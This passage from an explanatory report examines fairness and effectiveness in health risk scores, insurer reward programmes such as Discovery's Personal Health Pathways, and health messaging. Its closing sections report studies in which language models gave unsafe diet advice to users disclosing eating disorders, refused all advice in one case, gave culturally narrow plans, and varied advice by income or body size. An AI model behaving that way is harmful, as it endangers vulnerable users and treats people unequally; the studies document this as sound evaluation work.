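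Racial categories are also crude. Doctors sometimes have to guess or ask a patient's race, as Nolen describes doing to complete the old heart calculator. Even a correct category can be too broad. In the Kaiser audit by Au and colleagues, PREVENT's predictions for Asian adults were 1.18 times too high on average. Dividing them all by 1.18 would leave Korean adults' predictions about 18% too high and make Southeast Asian adults' predictions, which were already nearly right, about 12% too low. Finer categories would help if people reported their own ethnicity and each group were large enough to study. Khor and colleagues left out multiracial patients because there were too few.

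Some people may also lose trust in a programme that uses their race. Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,750 American adults for *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*. About 80% preferred their doctor to use all available information, including race. About 29% of Black and 30% of Hispanic respondents wanted race left out, compared with 17% of white and Asian respondents. Only 8% were uncomfortable with a doctor using race if the doctor explained how and why, compared with 31% if the doctor used it without asking.

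Replacing race with other social information might not reassure people. In a survey about a cancer score, 39% of respondents were uncomfortable with the use of income and 22% with postcode, but only 9% with race. Manski accepts that some patients may take offence but thinks giving up accuracy for that reason would be a serious mistake. The survey was about doctors, so it provides little evidence about supermarkets. A retailer that guessed its customers' ethnicity from their surnames would be using it without asking them, and many customers probably trust a shop less than a doctor.

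### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to recalibrate the score for each group, raising or lowering its predictions to match observed outcomes. With enough data, analysts can do this for combinations of groups. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes a study of more than a million people that recalibrated a heart score and a bone-fracture score by age, sex, ethnicity, social position and immigration history, in groups of at least 5,000. A related method, multicalibration, keeps adjusting the predictions until they are close to the observed rates in every group and score band. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used it, allowing an error of one percentage point, but left out groups below 0.1% of the sample because corrections for very small groups can fit chance patterns.

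Recalibration requires data on each person's ethnicity and later health, which a retailer usually lacks. It also doesn't always work. PREVENT underestimated Black patients' risk in a study of 2.5 million American veterans, and recalibration only partly closed the gap. At Duke University's health system, adding race and social circumstances made no material difference. Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026) suggest in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* that the problem is how PREVENT handles deaths from other causes. It treats cancer, overdose, suicide and injury as one category, although their mix varies between populations, and ordinary recalibration can't correct that. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

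Recalibration would not change the scores for groups A and B, because they are already calibrated. To make the two groups' error rates equal, the programme would need a different cut-off for each group. The table compares this with other ways of choosing whom to invite. Because the score has only two values, some options use a lottery among people with the same score.

| Approach | Invitations | Future cases found | Sensitivity, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
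|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 800 | 240 | 60%, 90% | 16%, 53% |
| Equal selection rates | 800 | 190 | 70%, 60% | 37%, 35% |
| Equal error rates | about 940 | about 218 | 73%, 73% | 42%, 42% |
| Sensitivity in A raised to 90% | 1,400 | 270 | 90%, 90% | 79%, 53% |
| Invite everyone | 2,000 | 300 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

With equal error rates, the programme sends about 140 more invitations than with one cut-off and finds about 22 fewer cases. It invites about 255 people in A who have a 5% risk and turns away about 115 people in B who have a 30% risk. Those 115 could reasonably object that they lost their places because of their ethnicity. Paulus and Kent warn that using a protected characteristic to ration healthcare raises much the same concerns as using it in lending or sentencing. Raising A's sensitivity to 90% takes no places from people in B, but it requires 600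 more invitations to find 30 more cases. That could be worthwhile for a cheap blood test but would be hard to justify for a year-long course.

Better data can reduce the conflict between measures of fairness, because the more accurate a score is, the closer its error rates can come to being equal across groups. They can also remove the reason for using race. Nolen's article reports that laboratories now use cystatin C more to estimate kidney function, because the level of this protein depends less on muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a calculator that predicts whether a woman can give birth vaginally after a caesarean. The old version lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women. A newer version replaced race with factors such as chronic high blood pressure and performed equally well.

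A substitute for race can be too weak, though. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports that predicted risk fell more for Black patients than for others under the new calculator, and that PREVENT's optional deprivation measure only partly offset this larger fall. Better data also cost money, and to collect them a supermarket would need customers to answer questions about their families or take blood tests. Those who declined might be the ones it already knew least about.

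Giving everyone the same advice avoids the need for a cut-off. In Khor and colleagues' study, offering intensive follow-up to every Hispanic patient scored better on a measure that weighs cases found against unnecessary tests than using any of the four models. For white patients, whose cancer returned less often, it scored much worse than the models. In the example of groups A and B, inviting everyone would require 1,200 more letters than the single cut-off to reach the remaining 60 future cases. A supermarket could easily send everyone a tip about salt, but it could not enrol everyone on a course with 1,000 places. It could invite everyone to apply and draw lots, which would give each applicant the same chance, but many places would then go to people at low risk.

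## Choosing people by risk or by expected benefit

Choosing people by risk score can waste places on a programme, as a lottery can, because the people most likely to fall ill aren't always the people the advice would help most. If someone's high diabetes risk comes mainly from their age and family history, a course on diet may barely change it. Someone at moderate risk who has put on weight since taking a desk job might benefit much more from the course.

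### Risk, effect and the chance of acting

Expected benefit is the improvement in health that a model predicts advice will cause in a person. A simple version multiplies three numbers:

expected benefit = probability of acting × baseline risk × relative risk reduction

Baseline risk is the person's chance of illness without the advice. The relative risk reduction is the fraction of that risk that the recommended action removes. A propensity is an estimate of the probability that the person will take that action.

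Suppose person A has a 40% risk of diabetes, which completing a course would reduce by a relative 5%, to 38%. Person B has a 20% risk, which the course would reduce by a relative 30%, to 14%. If each has a 50% chance of completing the course, A's expected benefit is 1 percentage point and B's is 3. A programme that ranked people by risk would invite A first, although the expected benefit of inviting B is three times as large.

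Now suppose B works evenings, when the course meets, and has only a 0.1 probability of completing it. B's expected benefit falls to 0.6 points, below A's. This ranking is right for an evening course, since B would probably not complete it. But analysts who looked only at the ranking would miss that B's need for help hasn't changed, and that a morning class that restored the probability to 0.5 would add 2.4 points to B's expected benefit, more than twice what A gains from an invitation.

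The formula also assumes that nobody acts without an invitation. Strictly, the first number should be the difference the invitation makes. If a person has an 85% chance of getting a blood test anyway and a 90% chance after a letter, the letter adds only 5 percentage points, but a propensity model would usually output the 90%.

If the propensity and the relative risk reduction were the same for everyone, ranking people by risk would also rank them by benefit. There is some reason to doubt that they are the same for lifestyle advice. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes research on British and Japanese volunteers that measured the extra disease risk associated with obesity or smoking. This extra risk mostly had a weak or negative correlation with genetic risk, so the people at highest genetic risk would not necessarily benefit most from losing weight or quitting smoking. However,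 the research did not test what happened when people changed their habits.

### How Personal Health Pathways chooses actions

*Optimising shared-value through Personal Health Pathways* (2024), published by the South African insurer Discovery, describes in unusual detail a consumer programme that uses both expected effects and propensities. The programme is designed for the 2.2 million adult members of the Discovery Health Medical Scheme, a non-profit health fund that Discovery administers. Members receive a short list of "next best actions" through an app or WhatsApp and earn rewards for completing them.

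This programme selects which possible actions go on each member's list, rather than which members get a place. Discovery's example is an overweight 50-year-old man with diabetes and high cholesterol. His 12 possible actions include a blood-sugar test, a visit to a podiatrist, a flu vaccine and walking 5,000 steps three times in a week.

Discovery says its value model estimates how much each action would contribute to a member's long-term health, but its diagram of the model gives the outcome as "health cost reduction". The model uses the member's age, gender, chronic conditions, insurance claims, clinical data and status in the Vitality rewards scheme. A separate propensity model uses similar data, along with the member's record of completing earlier actions, to estimate how likely the member is to complete each action.

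The system uses both estimates to rank the actions, but Discovery does not give the formula. If the system multiplies them, a valuable action that a member rarely completes will rank lower. A man who can't get to a clinic during the day might then see a step target ranked above a blood test that would help him more.

The rule for rewards works the other way. Rewards rise with an action's value and fall with the member's propensity, so people get more for doing something they would probably have skipped. In its simplest form, the rule would be:

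reward = k × value ÷ propensity

Here k is a constant that sets how generous the scheme is. Suppose a blood test is worth R200 (200 rand) and k is 0.1. A member with a propensity of 0.8 would be offered R25, and one with a propensity of 0.2 would be offered R100. The average payout would be R20 in both cases, because the second member is a quarter as likely to claim. It would rise only if the larger reward led more people like the second member to take the test.

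### Do healthy habits cause the savings?

Discovery's main evidence comes from 64,363 members with diabetes. Its analysts followed them over five-year periods between 2013 and 2019, for a total of 156,655 observations. In each period, the analysts took a baseline, then recorded members' habits, and then counted deaths and hospital costs. They measured clinical habits by how consistently a member completed recommended actions such as collecting medicine and having blood tests. Only about 13% of members with diabetes had strong clinical habits.

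The analysts used a causal forest, an algorithm that estimates how much difference an action would make, whereas an ordinary prediction model estimates who will fall ill. It repeatedly splits people into groups so that the estimated effect of the action differs as much as possible between them, then averages the results of many such splits. Discovery reports the following reductions for changing from a poor habit to a strong one.

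| Habit | Deaths | Hospital costs | Value per R1 of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 16% | 13% | R2.50 |
| Physical activity | 18% | 16% | R3.90 |

Nobody assigned these habits at random, and a causal forest can't correct for that by itself. The results are causal only if, after the analysts' adjustments, members with good and poor habits were alike in everything else that affected their health. The analysts adjusted for many factors, including age, gender, family size, insurance plan, the severity of diabetes and high blood pressure, cancer, hospital admissions and past claims. The published list does not include smoking, education or income, although the type of plan probably partly reflects income. A member who keeps every appointment may also smoke less and have a job that allows time off.

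Illness can also cause poor habits. Someone whose heart is failing will walk less in the years before they die, which makes inactivity look more dangerous than it is. Adjusting for illness at the start removes only part of this problem, because people also fall ill while the analysts are recording their habits. Hospital costs also understate illness in members who struggle to get treatment. Discovery gives no margins of error for the figures in the table.

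The returns on rewards also depend on the assumption that personalised rewards create habits. The study estimates how habits affect health but does not test this assumption. Discovery reports that members who joined its diabetes care programme in 2023 raised their average clinical habit score from 0.53 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these members chose to join and may already have been planning to take better care of themselves. Discovery could test the effect of personalised rewards by giving them to a random half of members and flat rewards to the rest.

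### Who gains from the reward rule?

Discovery argues that people with low propensities face higher barriers and need more encouragement. If members on low incomes complete fewer actions because of shift work or the cost of transport, the rule offers them more money. This is an advantage over many of the scores described earlier, which leave such people out.

A propensity model learns from what people did, which doesn't show whether those who didn't act were unwilling or unable. A reward of R100 may persuade a reluctant member to have a blood test, but it won't help someone who is free only at weekends, when the clinic is closed. Reliable members might also object to getting only R25 for the same test.

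The Vitality scheme has other incentives that favour people who are already active. According to Computer Weekly's *Insurer Vitality forges closer ties with Google for AI-powered customer health boost*, members start at Bronze status and collect points to reach higher tiers. Higher tiers can bring lower renewal prices or a lower excess, the part of a claim that the customer pays. TechCentral reported that engaged clients could save up to 33% on premiums. An occasional large reward is unlikely to compensate someone who rarely completes an action for missing a discount of that size.

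The value model raises a different concern, inferred from its design rather than found by an audit. If an insurer spends less on one group's care, as the 2019 hospital audit found for Black patients, preventing the same illness in that group will save less money. Suppose two members are equally ill, but the second gets less care, so their expected hospital costs are a quarter lower. An exercise habit that cut both members' costs by the same percentage would save a quarter less for the second.

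That shortfall would reduce the second member's rewards, but it wouldn't change the order of their list if it affected every action equally. The order would change if they were missing only some kinds of care. For example, if they had trouble getting surgery, actions that prevent operations would appear to save little and would move down the list.

The second member's low propensity could outweigh their lower value when Discovery sets a reward, but it would lower their priority further if an insurer used the same estimates to choose people. Suppose the first member has a propensity of 0.6 and the second 0.3. Dividing value by propensity gives the second member a reward 50% larger than the first member's. An insurer deciding whom a nurse should call might instead multiply value by propensity, which would give the second member a priority score less than half the first member's.

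An insurer can avoid the problem with cost by valuing actions in years of healthy life, as Vitality's British business did in an earlier system. The company's *Next Best Action explained* describes models that used an online health questionnaire to find the one change, such as quitting smoking or losing weight, that would add the most healthy years to a member's life.

### What Vitality AI has changed

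In November 2025, Vitality (2025) announced Vitality AI, a platform developed with Google. It applies Google's Gemini models and cloud software to a dataset with more than 2,800 dimensions, including people's "propensity for incentives". The basic method seems unchanged. Discovery's *South African innovation at the heart of global health transformation* describes the platform as making Personal Health Pathways more intelligent, faster and easier to expand "without changing its core design". A Vitality factsheet still describes a recommender that combines each action's effect on long-term health with how likely the person is to complete it.

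The clearest changes are in speed and explanation. In an interview for *Vitality launches AI insights and platform with Google* (Thomas, 2025), Emile Stipp, who runs Vitality AI, said that the propensity models update continually, whether or not people act, and that a new notification can follow within minutes of new data. He also said that members can usually click through to see which data led to a recommendation. That could help someone with an injured knee discover that the system doesn't know about the injury. The platform also converts predicted health outcomes into insurance value, so the concern about cost may still apply.

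With faster updating, a member who ignores a suggestion could lose the chance to act on it later. This would happen if ignoring it lowers the member's estimated propensity to complete the action, and a lower propensity moves the action off the list. Someone who ignored three reminders during a family crisis could stop seeing the screening test altogether, unless the system sometimes offers actions it expects people to skip.

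One newer feature makes the action easier instead of raising the reward. Members who have linked an activity tracker but have done little exercise recently get a personalised daily step target that starts lower and rises over time (Vitality, 2026). In a trial, members who had reached 5,000 steps less than once a week went on to do so nearly three times a week on average. Part of that rise may have happened anyway, because people selected during an unusually inactive spell tend to become more active afterwards. Inactive members without a linked tracker can't be selected.

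Vitality is now selling the platform to American employers. Randall (2026), in *Vitality AI targets rising employer costs with health data*, reports that more than 210,000 people have received an action chosen by AI since June 2025 and that 54% have completed at least one. Vitality also says that clients who engaged with its model had 4% lower healthcare claims costs on average. An outside firm reviewed that figure, but the data came from Vitality, and clients who engaged may differ from those who didn't in the same ways that members with good habits differ from other members.

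Companies also use "benefit" more loosely. Cigna (2026), another insurer, announced that predictive analytics would help it identify customers who "would benefit from earlier support" and reduce medical costs by $200 million over three years. A model that only predicted which customers would have high costs could fit that description.

### Comparing the two ways of choosing

The best-known comparison comes from blood-pressure treatment, because researchers could use randomized trials. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) combined two trials with 10,672 participants. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 120 in some patients and below 140 in the others. The researchers used a causal forest to estimate how much the stricter target would reduce each person's chance of cardiovascular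 disease within three years.

They then compared two rules for choosing whom to treat. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of 130 or more reduced risk by an average of 1.65 percentage points among those treated, while treating everyone with a positive estimated benefit reduced it by 9.36 points. About 79% of the people with high blood pressure benefited from the stricter target.

The larger figure is hard to believe. One of the trials, SPRINT, found that the stricter target reduced cardiovascular risk by about 25%. At that rate, a gain of 9.36 percentage points would require a three-year risk of about 37%, far above the trial's average. Either the treatment's relative effect varies greatly between people or the estimate is too high. Inoue and colleagues call for further validation.

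Another analysis of SPRINT supports the traditional approach. Physician's Weekly reported that people with higher predicted cardiovascular risk gained more from the stricter target in absolute terms. A similar relative reduction for everyone would produce this pattern, since a 25% reduction lowers a 12% risk by 3 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1 percentage point.

Gore, Discovery's chief executive, also believes that less healthy people have more to gain. In *How AI-powered solutions enable preventive health at scale*, he claims that better habits can add 6% to the lifespan of a moderately healthy 30-year-old and 45% to that of an unhealthy 70-year-old. If these percentages refer to remaining life, the contrast is smaller in years, since a 30-year-old with 50 years left would gain 3 years and a 70-year-old with 10 years left would gain 4.5.

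Lifestyle programmes often send reminders, and the best evidence on whom to remind comes from education. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 community-college students in New York. Randomly chosen students received texts and emails urging them to renew their financial-aid applications. In 2017 the messages raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

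The researchers then asked which students a college should contact if it could reach only some of them. Choosing the students least likely to apply did very poorly. The best policy put students with intermediate chances of applying first, and contacting half of the students this way achieved about 75% of the benefit of contacting everyone, compared with 50% for a random half.

A simple model explains why. Suppose a reminder raises everyone's odds of acting by 30%. Someone with a 50% chance of acting rises to about 56.5%, a gain of 6.5 points, but someone with a 5% chance gains only 1.4 points and someone with a 95% chance gains 1.1. A text can be enough to get people in the middle to act, but people with a low chance may have a problem that a text doesn't solve. In the experiment, the messages had less effect on students who had dropped out.

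If letters about blood tests work in a similar way, the people least likely to get tested will gain least from another letter. Leaving them out would save postage but could widen existing gaps in health. They may need a different kind of help, just as Athey and colleagues mention developing other messages for students who respond less. Discovery's larger rewards are one attempt to provide such help.

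A study of American Medicaid patients suggests that choosing by expected benefit can favour people with practical problems when a programme can solve them. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) followed 9,266 adults in Washington State, all from the 30% at highest risk of emergency visits or hospital stays. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by risk, while the other switched to ranking them by how much their visits were likely to fall if they had help from pharmacists, therapists and community health workers.

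Only about 20% of the patients in the top third of one list were also in the top third of the other. Patients ranked high by risk tended to have several long-term illnesses and many past visits, while those ranked high by expected benefit tended to have newer illnesses and problems such as a denied prescription or a recent loss of reliable access to food. Staff could do something about these problems, so having one raised a patient's expected benefit. B's working hours lowered B's expected benefit from the evening course because nobody offered to change the timetable.

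Clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patients per month than expected, a drop of about half, which is remarkably large for a change in the order of a call list. Staff engaged only about 31% of patients, and visits among those patients fell by 208.4 per 1,000 per month. That would account for a drop of about 64 across the whole group. The rest would have to come from patients staff never engaged, from chance or from other differences between the clinics. The health system and Waymark, the company that provided the care, chose which clinics would switch, and four of the five researchers work for Waymark.

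The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which used a lottery to offer Medicaid to people on low incomes, provides stronger evidence that people with low past spending can have high need. On average, coverage did not significantly lower blood pressure. But Inoue describes a later analysis in which blood pressure did improve in a subgroup with little or no previous healthcare spending. A programme that chose people by predicted medical costs would probably have given this subgroup the lowest priority.

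Researchers are starting to estimate individual effects for digital health programmes too. *Heterogeneous associations of a mobile health-based disease management program on uncontrolled hypertension* (2026) applies these methods to annual check-up data in Japan. Like Discovery's study, it is observational, so confounding could bias its estimates.

### How reliable are the estimates for small groups?

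Nobody can check an estimated benefit for one person, because that person either gets the advice or doesn't. Researchers can only compare average outcomes between similar people who did and didn't get it, which takes many participants. Suppose a course reduces five-year diabetes risk from 10% to 8%. If a trial in one ethnic group had 200 people on the course and 200 off it, the margin of error around the 2-point benefit would be about ±5.6 points, so the course could appear harmful. With 5,000 people in each arm, the margin would be about ±1.1 points.

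Comparing the benefit between two groups takes even more people. If the course reduced risk by 2 percentage points in one ethnic group and 1 point in another, even a trial with 5,000 people per arm in each group would estimate the 1-point difference with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Few retailers or insurers will run a trial that large.

The estimates in the student experiment were unreliable even with tens of thousands of participants. When the causal forest predicted that one set of students would gain 10 points more than another, the real difference was typically between 5.5 and 7.9 points, depending on the year and the data used. Athey and colleagues explain that a causal forest can also pull the estimate for an unusual person towards the overall average, because there are few similar people in its data. If advice worked well for most people and badly for a small minority, the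 model might predict that it worked fairly well for both groups.

The Medicaid study's results by race are quite uncertain. Ranking by benefit was associated with 64.7 fewer visits per 1,000 Black patients per month (margin of error 15 to 114) and 106.1 fewer per 1,000 white patients (74 to 138). Sheth and colleagues found no difference in effect by race. The two groups may have benefited equally, but the figures are also consistent with a much smaller benefit for Black patients.

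With limited data, a simpler model may work better. In the student experiment, a model that used only each student's predicted chance of applying did substantially better than the full causal forest. A diabetes programme could similarly take the average relative reduction from a large trial and multiply it by each person's risk and propensity. This would avoid mistaking noise for differences between groups, but it would also hide real differences. If a course relied on recipes that one ethnic group rarely cooks, the programme would be more likely to discover this by asking the people who dropped out.

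## What happens after the advice is sent

However carefully a programme chooses its recipients, they may ignore the advice, be unable to follow it, or come to harm by following it.

### Shopping advice and discounts

In *Supermarket Loyalty Card Data for Delivering and Evaluating Dietary Interventions*, Burgess, Suhag and Skatova reviewed 15 studies that used loyalty cards to deliver or evaluate efforts to improve diets. Eight studies found that the intervention worked, three found small or partial effects, and four found no effect. Two of the four that found no effect analysed the same Dutch trial. One of the eight that found the intervention worked had no control group. In that study, American shoppers listened to podcasts about foods rich in omega-3, and 59% of them bought more of these foods afterwards, but many might have done so anyway because shopping varies from month to month.

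Discounts and coupons mostly worked. In an American trial with 67 participants, half-price fruit and vegetables increased purchases, and people who got the discount lost an average of 1.33 kg, more than the control group. The Dutch trial combined 25% discounts with more prominent displays of healthy food and found no effect on diet. Its researchers suggested that working with the supermarket had limited what they could try. The trial promoted healthy products but did not discourage unhealthy ones, which would have reduced the retailer's sales, and it covered only about 20% of the items it could have included.

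Personalised feedback, the closest of these methods to Tesco's imagined salt message, did worse. A Swiss app that analysed people's baskets and a British trial that gave people reports on the saturated fat in their shopping both produced small improvements that could have been due to chance. A British website that gave feedback on ready meals and pizza had no effect. But personalised coupons improved what American shoppers bought, and in-store sessions with dietitians who had seen people's purchase records helped them keep to a diet for high blood pressure. Feedback may need to come with a financial incentive or personal support to work. The trials were small, though, and the saturated-fat trial assigned only 48 people to get feedback, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

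Most of these studies measured purchases at only one chain. In a trial of traffic-light labels, sales of sugary drinks fell, but the researchers couldn't rule out that people were buying the drinks elsewhere. As Burgess and colleagues describe them, none of the 15 interventions relied on a predicted risk of disease.

Advice from doctors may be more effective. *Healthcare-delivered lifestyle recommendations and their association with health behaviors in Iran* cites American research in which people with diabetes or high blood pressure who had received lifestyle advice had about twice the odds of losing weight. But doctors may give more advice to patients who seem ready to change, and patients who did change may remember the advice better. The article also cites stronger evidence from a randomized trial in Iran, in which structured counselling improved diet and activity and reduced body mass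 index. However, counselling takes far more effort than an app notification.

### Telling people that a model rates them high-risk

The largest direct test of a risk message concerned flu vaccination. In *Informing patients that they are at high risk for serious complications*, Shermohammed, Goren and colleagues (2021) studied 39,717 patients of Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, whom a model had placed in the top 10% for risk of flu followed by a complication. The researchers randomly chose three-quarters of them to receive messages saying they were at high risk. Some messages gave no reason, some mentioned a review of the patient's medical records, and some said a computer algorithm had done the analysis.

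About 42.6% of patients who got a risk message were vaccinated, compared with 40.3% of those who didn't, a relative increase of 5.7%. Geisinger therefore had to contact roughly 44 people for each additional vaccination. Mentioning the algorithm made no detectable difference. The effect was concentrated in the first month. After that, patients who got a message were slightly less likely than the others to get vaccinated, which suggests that some of them went earlier than they otherwise would have.

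The risk information may not have caused the increase. The control group received only Geisinger's usual reminders, while the other patients also got a letter that both described their risk and served as an additional reminder. An extra letter that didn't mention risk might have had the same effect. In another trial, monthly online messages to American adults with diabetes produced a similar gain. According to *Digital intervention increases influenza vaccination rates for people with diabetes*, 64.2% of the people who got messages reported a flu vaccination, compared with 61.1% of those who didn't.

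A flu vaccination takes one visit, while a diabetes course lasts a year and a change of diet has to last much longer. If a letter raises vaccination rates by two or three percentage points, a supermarket shouldn't expect a similar letter to have a larger effect on its customers' eating habits.

### Where people are lost

People can miss out because they aren't invited, don't enrol, or can't do what the programme asks. Suppose a course would help 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. The programme invites 80% of A, half of them enrol, and 60% of those finish, so 240 people complete the course. In B, it invites 60%, 40% of them enrol, and 40% of those finish, so 96 complete it. An audit of invitations alone would find a gap of 80% to 60% and miss most of the difference in how many people finish. Raising B's invitation rate to A's would produce 128 finishers, while raising its completion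 rate to A's instead would produce 144.

In the Geisinger trial, the researchers could send letters to 99% of the patients they wanted to inform, but they could reach only 68% through the online patient portal and 55% by text. A programme that communicated only through an app or by text would fail to reach many of the people it meant to invite.

Enrolment can be very low even when contact details are good. For the British trial of feedback on ready meals and pizza, a supermarket emailed 50,000 cardholders and 496 took part, about 1%. At least three-quarters of the participants were white and two-thirds were women. These figures don't show which groups were more likely to enrol, because that also depends on the ethnicity and sex of the 50,000. In another British study, letters attracted more interest than emails, texts, approaches in shops, or advertisements on receipts and Facebook.

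Some of the trials in the review recruited many people on low incomes. Same-day coupons for half-price fruit and vegetables worked in one of these trials, and traffic-light labels combined with a 5% discount worked in another. A third trial promoted the ingredients of cheap healthy meals together in the shop and sent weekly reminders, but had no effect. Cutting the price removes an obstacle that reminders don't, but the trials also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

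A review by Harbers et al. in *Nutrition Journal* describes education aimed at individuals as having limited effect on poorer adults' diets, with a risk of widening inequalities. Nudges, such as putting healthier food in a more prominent place, sometimes had larger effects in poorer groups, but few studies had examined this.

The American diabetes course is adapted from an intensive programme that researchers tested in a randomized trial of about 3,200 adults, published in 2002. The programme reduced new cases of diabetes by 58% over about three years compared with a placebo, and the effect did not differ significantly between men and women or between ethnic groups. The participants had volunteered for a trial and had personal coaches. If the ordinary course works less well for one group, it would therefore make sense to check who could attend and finish it before concluding that the group's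 bodies respond differently.

In the Geisinger trial, 33.1% of patients under 65 were vaccinated, compared with 57.0% of older patients. The messages raised vaccination by a relative 8.3% in the younger group and 3.2% in the older group, but the difference in effect could have been due to chance. The trial provides little evidence about ethnic differences because 95.6% of the patients were white. The loyalty-card studies have a similar weakness, since women outnumbered men in nearly all of them and most participants whose ethnicity was reported were white.

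Some obstacles to following advice are obvious without a trial. A wheelchair user can't reach a target of 5,000 steps, however large the reward. Someone whose only nearby shop sells little fresh food will struggle to follow a tip to buy more vegetables.

### Weight-loss messages and eating disorders

A shopper who buys diet drinks, meal-replacement shakes and kitchen scales may be dieting or may have an eating disorder, so a system that identifies likely dieters from their purchases will probably also pick out some people with anorexia or bulimia. Advice to count calories or lose weight could then encourage the behaviour that is making them ill.

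Gak, Olojo and Salehi interviewed people with histories of disordered eating about the weight-loss advertisements they kept seeing online (*The distressing ads that persist*, 2022). The advertisements reinforced low self-esteem and deepened existing anxieties about food and exercise. Gak and colleagues partly blamed crude estimates of what is relevant to a person and long-lasting personal data that can keep exposing a vulnerability. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) also warns that advertisements aimed at a mental health condition can harm the people who have it.

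These interviews are good evidence that the harm happens and of how. They can't show how common it is, or whether a supermarket's message about a healthy-eating course would have the same effect as an advertisement for diet pills. To find out, a programme would have to follow up recipients and compare them with similar people who received no message.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, create a related risk because they write new advice for each user. For *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues wrote 11,712 requests for diet advice and gave them to three fairly small, older models. One of the researchers, a clinician who specialises in eating disorders, judged a sample of 268 answers.

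Some requests were ordinary, such as asking what to eat today. The clinician still judged 1 of 23 answers from one model, 7 of 22 from another and 7 of 23 from the third to be unsafe. When users disclosed an eating disorder and asked an ordinary question, such as whether they could eat butter, she judged 21 of 23 answers from the model Qwen to be unsafe. Another model, Gemma, refused to give advice in every case she reviewed, and she judged all of its refusals safe. But the clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted wanted answers that balanced safety with empathy, so always refusing also has a drawback.

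These numbers come from one clinician and small samples, and larger, newer models may do better. But the ordinary requests resemble what a shopper might ask a supermarket's meal planner, and a company can't count on vulnerable users to identify themselves.

### Risk labels and false reassurance

People who are told in a letter that they are at high risk might be frightened, or feel that the sender disapproves of their body or habits. The Geisinger trial offers limited reassurance. Only 3 of the 29,784 patients who were told they were at high risk complained, and 0.47% of those who got texts opted out of further ones. But the trial did not measure anxiety, and most people who feel anxious don't write to complain. The letters also came from the patients' own health system and offered a quick remedy, neither of which would be true of a supermarket's letter about diabetes.

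False reassurance is the opposite problem. The imaginary supermarket that invited 1,000 shoppers to its course missed 700 others who would develop diabetes. If it contacted only the high scorers, those 700 people would hear nothing and might not change their behavior. Suppose it instead told them they were at low risk. If 10% had been planning to get a blood test and half of those changed their minds because of the message, 35 people would skip a useful test.

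The CDC's questionnaire gives low scorers a reassuring message to keep up the good work. Geisinger's trial can't show how such messages affect people, because it enrolled only patients in the top 10%. An organisation could measure the effect by withholding the message from a random half of low scorers and comparing how many in each half later had a blood test. Consumer health scores could plausibly cause anxiety or false reassurance, but neither effect has been measured well.

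### Advice for somebody else's life

Unsuitable advice is easier to document, because researchers can read it. In *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, Chan and Kwek (2025) asked GPT-4o mini about patients with various risks for heart disease, without stating their sex or ethnicity. The model recommended the Mediterranean diet in 9 of 18 answers and suggested only Western lifestyle changes. It never mentioned social circumstances such as poverty. In three answers it confused the Mediterranean diet with DASH, a diet designed to lower blood pressure, so the advice could be wrong for the patient's condition as well as their culture.

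Pucci and colleagues noticed that the models they tested mostly suggested Western foods, often ones better suited to people with higher incomes. They didn't vary the users' culture or income, so they couldn't say whether the models would have adapted their advice. Neither study followed anyone who received the advice. A person who usually cooks Nigerian or Korean food might ignore a Mediterranean meal plan, or might spend extra money following it when a few changes to familiar dishes would have worked as well.

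Exercise plans can reflect similar assumptions. In *Algorithmic fairness in AI-based fitness advice*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2026) created 108 fictional users with matched health needs and varied their income, insurance or home county. They scored the cost of each exercise plan from its price, travel, equipment and need for a gym. With a plain prompt, the model DeepSeek gave costlier plans to users in richer settings than to those in poorer ones. The researchers then told the model to avoid stereotypes about income and prefer low-cost options. They also tried both prompts on three other models, with 36 of the users.

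| Model | Cost gap, plain prompt | Cost gap, low-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.306 | 0.139 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.875 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.417 | 0.292 |
| GLM-5 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

DeepSeek's average score was 2.139, and its gap of 0.306 was about 14% of that. The gap was 0.167 when the researchers changed users' income and 0.417 when they changed users' insurance, though neither change affected what exercise the users needed.

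The cheaper plans may not have been worse. Someone without money for a gym probably wants a plan that doesn't need one. The difference would be unfair if people the model treated as poor missed out on a better option, but Bao and colleagues did not test the plans on anyone, and they chose the weights in the cost score themselves. They did find one sign that asking for cheaper plans could make them worse. Only about 5% of the plans from the low-cost prompt met a rough minimum for the amount and intensity of exercise, compared with 25% when the model was told to follow public-health guidelines without the instruction about cost. When the researchers chose the cheaper plan from those that met the minimum, if any did, the share meeting it returned to 25% and the cost gap stayed smaller.

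### Changing only who the user is

A language model can give two people different advice when they ask the same question. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 97 questions about food, exercise and weight from an online eating-disorder forum. They gave each question to three recent models, once alone and 16 times with a short biography that varied the user's race, sex or body mass index (BMI). Another language model then rated every answer for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour. For each kind of harm, an answer earned two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high, and the researchers converted the total out of 14 to a percentage.

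Answers were safer for women than for men, and for white users than for Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally under five percentage points, or less than one point on the 14-point scale. The gap by body size was much larger. Answers to users with a low BMI scored about 15 percentage points higher than answers to users with a high BMI in two models, and 25 percentage points higher in the third. A gap of 15 percentage points is about two points on the scale, equivalent to dropping one level in two of the seven categories.

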